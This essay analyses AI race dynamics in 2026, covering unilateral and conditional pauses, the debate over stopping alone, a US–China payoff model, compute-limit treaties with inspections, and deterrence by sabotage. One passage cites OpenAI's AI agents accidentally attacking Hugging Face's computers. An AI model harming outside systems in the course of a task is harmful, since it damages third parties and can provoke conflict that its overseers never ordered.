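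In November Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one of its rules, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress. He also estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

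These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the measures a company can most easily take alone gain very little time. Their main value would be as an example to other companies. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Companies would probably copy the use of outside evaluators more readily than a halt, since they can adopt it without giving up much.

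### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Some people who think AI could kill everyone want its developers to stop unilaterally. The writer Scott Alexander named this position SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") in an essay opposing it, *Against SURA*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. On this view, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their worried employees should resign, whatever their job and no matter how much worse the competitors are. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China carries on.

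Alexander divides the options into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, everything people might do without one. He prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so a large share of the good outcomes depend on Plan C going well. Plan C goes better if the leading developers understand the danger. A call to stop makes that less likely, because only people who understand the danger will listen, leaving AI development to those who don't.

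*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) supports this with an economic argument. Delays and careful monitoring are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Likewise, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes stopping now look premature. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect the views in it.

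Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable versions of the call to stop would probably help even under Plan C, and that people who resign and raise the alarm plainly do some good. The events of September give him some support. Shortly before the companies' leaders called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. But Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, echoed the warning without leaving, so we can't tell from this episode whether resigning is necessary.

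Some of the disagreement is about morality. Mowshowitz thinks that building something that might kill everyone seems wrong in itself, whoever else is building it. Alexander compares a developer that stops alone to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil. In response, Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, compares joining the race to a group of citizens arming to overthrow the Mexican government before drug cartels can, while promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

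A country's nuclear weapons may protect it by deterring an attack, even if it never uses them, but an AI system that its makers can't control protects nobody, including them. Alexander's comparison leaves out this difference, so it is reasonable only if a developer is confident that it can control its system. Otherwise, winning the race doesn't prevent a disaster, because the winner's own system would cause it.

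### A pause with conditions

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a pause that one company starts and then ends if nobody else pauses. During the pause, the company stops training more advanced models, and perhaps also stops small-scale research meant to make models more capable. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them.

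A pause is easier to define when one company starts alone, because it can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. A joint pause would need a definition that fits every company, which takes time to negotiate. Irving suggests that the first company later work with others to strengthen its definition and make it compatible with theirs.

A conditional pause can also work the other way round, with a company promising to stop once its rivals do. Irving says companies would not necessarily find this easier to accept, although it looks safer because they give up nothing until their rivals stop. They would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour and intentions, which they seldom do. Several companies could also make the same promise and all keep building while each waited for another to stop first.

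A rough calculation shows when going first is worth the risk. Suppose a mutual slowdown would do ten times as much good as a failed two-month pause would do harm. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that others follow is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If the good and the harm were equal, the chance would have to be above 50%. Someone who thinks the next few years could decide whether humanity survives should therefore accept fairly poor odds, but a company that counts only its own profits should not.

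The condition also answers much of Decker's argument, because a company that pauses for two months loses at most two months of its lead, whereas one that stops for good eventually loses all of it. But the pause has to be long enough for rivals to respond and for outsiders to see that it is real. If a company announces pauses and resumes too often, its rivals will stop paying attention.

Alexander's position is closer to Irving's than their exchange suggests. In a passage Pace quotes, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take the danger most seriously. If those attempts fail, he objects to pressing one side to surrender. Irving's company doesn't surrender, because it resumes training if nobody else pauses. They still disagree about whether someone has to stop before anyone will negotiate seriously.

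### Racing ahead in order to be safe later

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to what Plan C asks of the careful companies in the meantime. He summarises the plan in four steps. The careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then concentrate on making one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

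Buterin thinks this plan is much the same as a cruder nationalist argument for winning the race. In both, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous and that its own members are the good people, so they should build it first. Against the plan, he cites an essay in which Alexander himself argued that logical debate is a better weapon than violence because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Racing fails that test because a careless company can race as well as a careful one. Buterin holds all of these views with only medium confidence.

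Developers' judgments of their own care support his view. Even if five companies are equally careful, at least one will probably think it is the safest and the one that Plan C needs in the lead. Several companies can reach this conclusion at once, and seeing the others hurry confirms each one's belief that it must hurry too.

Alexander replies that he also favours mutual bargains, and he concedes that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. He sees no better option if bargaining fails. Whether he is right depends largely on how long the lead is and how much time safety work needs.

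CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic would have a lead of less than a month when the time came to stop. The whole American industry is perhaps six to nine months ahead of China's. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. By any of these figures, the lead is too short unless AI itself can do most of the safety research very quickly. The companies hope it can, but Lifland calls their plans for this nebulous.

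So the short lead weakens Plan C more than it weakens a conditional pause. A company with a month's lead can't do much safety research in that time, but it may still persuade its rivals to pause by pausing first. The US government could then make the pause compulsory for American companies, but not for companies in China.

### The game between the United States and China

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly conclude that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Frost (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary published in September, warns that Western concerns will not slow China and Russia down. If so, one-sided restraint would put the West at a disadvantage and gain it nothing in return.

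Both claims can be true, because Martin and Kelly defend restraint by both sides, while Frost criticises restraint by one. The important disagreement is over what a state would do if it knew its rival was holding back. If it would race anyway, the problem is a prisoners' dilemma, but if it would hold back too, the problem is an assurance game, a coordination game like eradicating a disease.

A simple model shows how the danger of the technology determines whether restraint can begin with one state or needs an agreement. If both states hold back, each scores 0. Winning the race scores 10, losing it scores −10, and a disaster scores −100 for each state, whoever causes it. If one state races alone, it wins unless there is a disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but their haste makes a disaster 1.5 times as likely as if one races alone. The table shows the average score for one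 state.

| Chance of disaster if one state races | Both hold back | Only this state races | Only this state holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −7.5 |
| 12% | 0 | −3.2 | −20.8 | −18.0 |
| 20% | 0 | −12.0 | −28.0 | −30.0 |

Own numbers, chosen to show how the game changes with the danger.

At 5%, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and Frost's warning applies. At 12%, a state does better by doing whatever its rival does, which makes this a game of assurance. At 20%, even a purely selfish state should hold back if its rival races, because joining the race would add more danger than it is worth.

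With these numbers, once the danger passes 9%, the dilemma becomes a game of assurance, in which each state does best to hold back if its rival does. At about 17%, stopping becomes best even if the rival continues. These thresholds depend on what winning and losing are worth. If winning were worth only 5 and losing only −5, the first threshold would fall to 5%. Governments can therefore make restraint more likely by limiting what the winner could do to the loser, as well as by learning more about the risk.

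A state's confidence that its rival will hold back matters most when the danger is in the middle range. At a danger of 12%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 80% at a danger of 10% and falls to 13% at a danger of 15%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without numbers, writing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks an agreement with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence even if neither side trusted the other.

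The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because each government estimates the danger separately. Suppose the true danger is 12%, but one government thinks it is 5%. That government will race whatever its rival does. The other, which has judged the danger correctly, then loses less by racing too than by holding back. One government's underestimate is therefore enough to start a race that neither would have joined if both had known the true danger.

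This makes shared evidence of danger unusually valuable and gives some support to Martin and Kelly. But their conclusion holds only if both governments believe the danger is high compared with the prize. Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster faces a prisoners' dilemma even when the danger is considerable.

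### Could one country go first?

Lifland applies the idea of a conditional pause to the United States. The government would halt research and development on more advanced AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Meanwhile, it would look for ways to slow China down.

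In the model, an American pause could lead China to stop too if the danger is 12%, because it might raise China's confidence that the Americans had stopped above the necessary 47%. At 5%, the pause would fail, because China would prefer to race even if it were certain that the Americans had stopped. The two governments might learn which situation they were in by trying a pause, but the United States would lose part of its lead.

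Beijing would have its own reason to doubt a pause that froze current positions, because the United States has about seven times China's computing power and could resume from a stronger position. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that limits both sides. American control over advanced chips makes such a threat credible, but the threat could also convince Beijing that Washington wants to win the race rather than slow it.

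The American lead over China allows some caution without an agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This seems right for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up less than half of a lead of six to nine months. The lead would not be enough for the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary.

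### What an agreement would need

An agreement must first define what the parties have to limit. A ban on "dangerous AI" would leave each government to judge its own systems, which would bring back the disagreement the agreement was meant to settle. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their abilities. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, and points out that people will, for now, keep disagreeing about whether a particular model is safe. Such a cap is cruder, but inspectors can measure how much computing power a company uses.

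The parties also need a way to check each other. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Anthropic has invited in outside evaluators, a small-scale version of this that is modelled partly on bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Foreign inspectors would be harder to accept, because the US government would worry that a Chinese inspector at Anthropic was stealing the company's methods, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about an American at DeepSeek.

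Chips are easier to inspect than methods. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Satellite images help, but the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's data centre was about four times the lower end. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement would need inspectors inside the buildings, devices that record what the chips are doing, or both.

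Hidden chips are a further problem. Restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reportedly reached China, or about 250,000 chips if each cost $40,000. If inspectors found 99% of them, 2,500 would remain. A small hidden cluster can do in years what a large data centre does in hours, so whether the remaining chips matter depends on how far below the dangerous level the parties set the limit.

If inspectors find a violation, the other parties need a response that works before the violator finishes the prohibited work. Trade penalties may take months to hurt. The parties also need terms for states outside the agreement, because a company restricted in one country could rent computers in another. They could refuse to sell chips to those states, as members of the ozone treaty refused to trade CFCs with non-members. This would work better for chips than for most goods, because very few companies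 can make the most advanced chips.

### A treaty or a threat

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a detailed treaty proposal. It is the "Plan S" that Lifland mentions as one possible deal. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and required monitoring of smaller runs above 10^22. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s where inspectors could monitor them.

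The numbers are fairly consistent with one another. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. Huawei's data centre, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could reach it in under nine hours, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. The 2,500 hidden chips would need about twelve days. A run a thousand times larger, at 10^27 operations, would take them 32 years, so a low limit gives inspectors time to find a cheat before it builds something much more capable.

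Better methods would shrink this margin. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much computing power. The proposal therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is much harder to enforce than the limit, because a few people can do such research on ordinary computers and much of it looks like other work.

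*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) relies on deterrence instead. It predicts that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival attempt this would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centres. If every state expected this response, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and combines it with controls to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

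| | The MIRI treaty | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above a fixed amount of computing | A bid for dominance, which each state judges for itself |
| How states find a breach | Declared chips and inspections | Spying |
| Response | Penalties, with sabotage or force as a last resort | Sabotage, with open attack as a last resort |
| Whose consent it needs | At least the United States and China | Nobody's |

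Deterrence has an advantage in that no state can veto it. It could also change the payoffs. In the model, racing alone is worth 4.5 to a state when the danger is 5%. If its rival's sabotage succeeded half the time and left the state with a loss of 5, the expected value of racing would be negative.

The weakness of deterrence is that its limit is vague. Under a treaty, both sides know in advance that 10^24 operations is too many, whereas under deterrence each has to guess from stolen information whether a project is a bid for dominance or an ordinary product. It may guess too late, since progress that depends on better methods is hard to see from outside, or it may attack a harmless project. If five states could each sabotage a harmless project, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one would attack is 41%. This is the spoiler case,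 with the added risk that the victim retaliates.

Sabotage also mainly delays a project, so how much the attacker benefits depends on how it uses the delay. The treaty's delay has a clearer purpose, which is to hold off development until it can proceed safely. But the treaty needs more political support than its proposers say exists now.

The treaty and the threat of sabotage can support each other. States would probably accept inspections more readily if they feared sabotage without them, and the treaty itself allows force as a last resort against states that refuse to stop. An agreed limit would also make a threat of sabotage less dangerous, because a state could avoid an attack by staying below the limit.

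### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are a long way from either unilateral restraint or an agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concerns about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to meet in September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) also lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House. Amodei reports that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

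A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without limiting anyone's research. For example, one country's AI agents might attack the other's computers by accident, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face. If the first country's government had no way to explain what had happened, it might face retaliation for an attack it never ordered. Regular use of the hotline could also give each side some evidence of whether the other reports its failures honestly, and a later agreement would need such evidence.

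Amodei says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has encouraged the whole American AI industry to accept outside evaluators. If American companies become used to inspection, the US government will have less to work out when it negotiates with China, though evaluators who report only to Americans can't reassure the Chinese government.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security without the two main rivals, the United States and China. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

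Starting with a few willing countries worked for the ozone treaty, which penalized countries that stayed out. The Paris Call has no such penalty, and its signatories would gain little assurance from it while the two governments with the most powerful developers remain outside. Google is also absent, even though its leaders had agreed in September that progress should slow, which shows how little a general call for restraint commits a company to.

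On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres can't require any state to take part, and the United States and China could each veto any attempt to impose a framework through the Security Council. A year is little time to negotiate a treaty, but AI can advance considerably in that time. If the American lead stays at six to nine months, Chinese developers will by that deadline have more capable models than any that American companies sell today.
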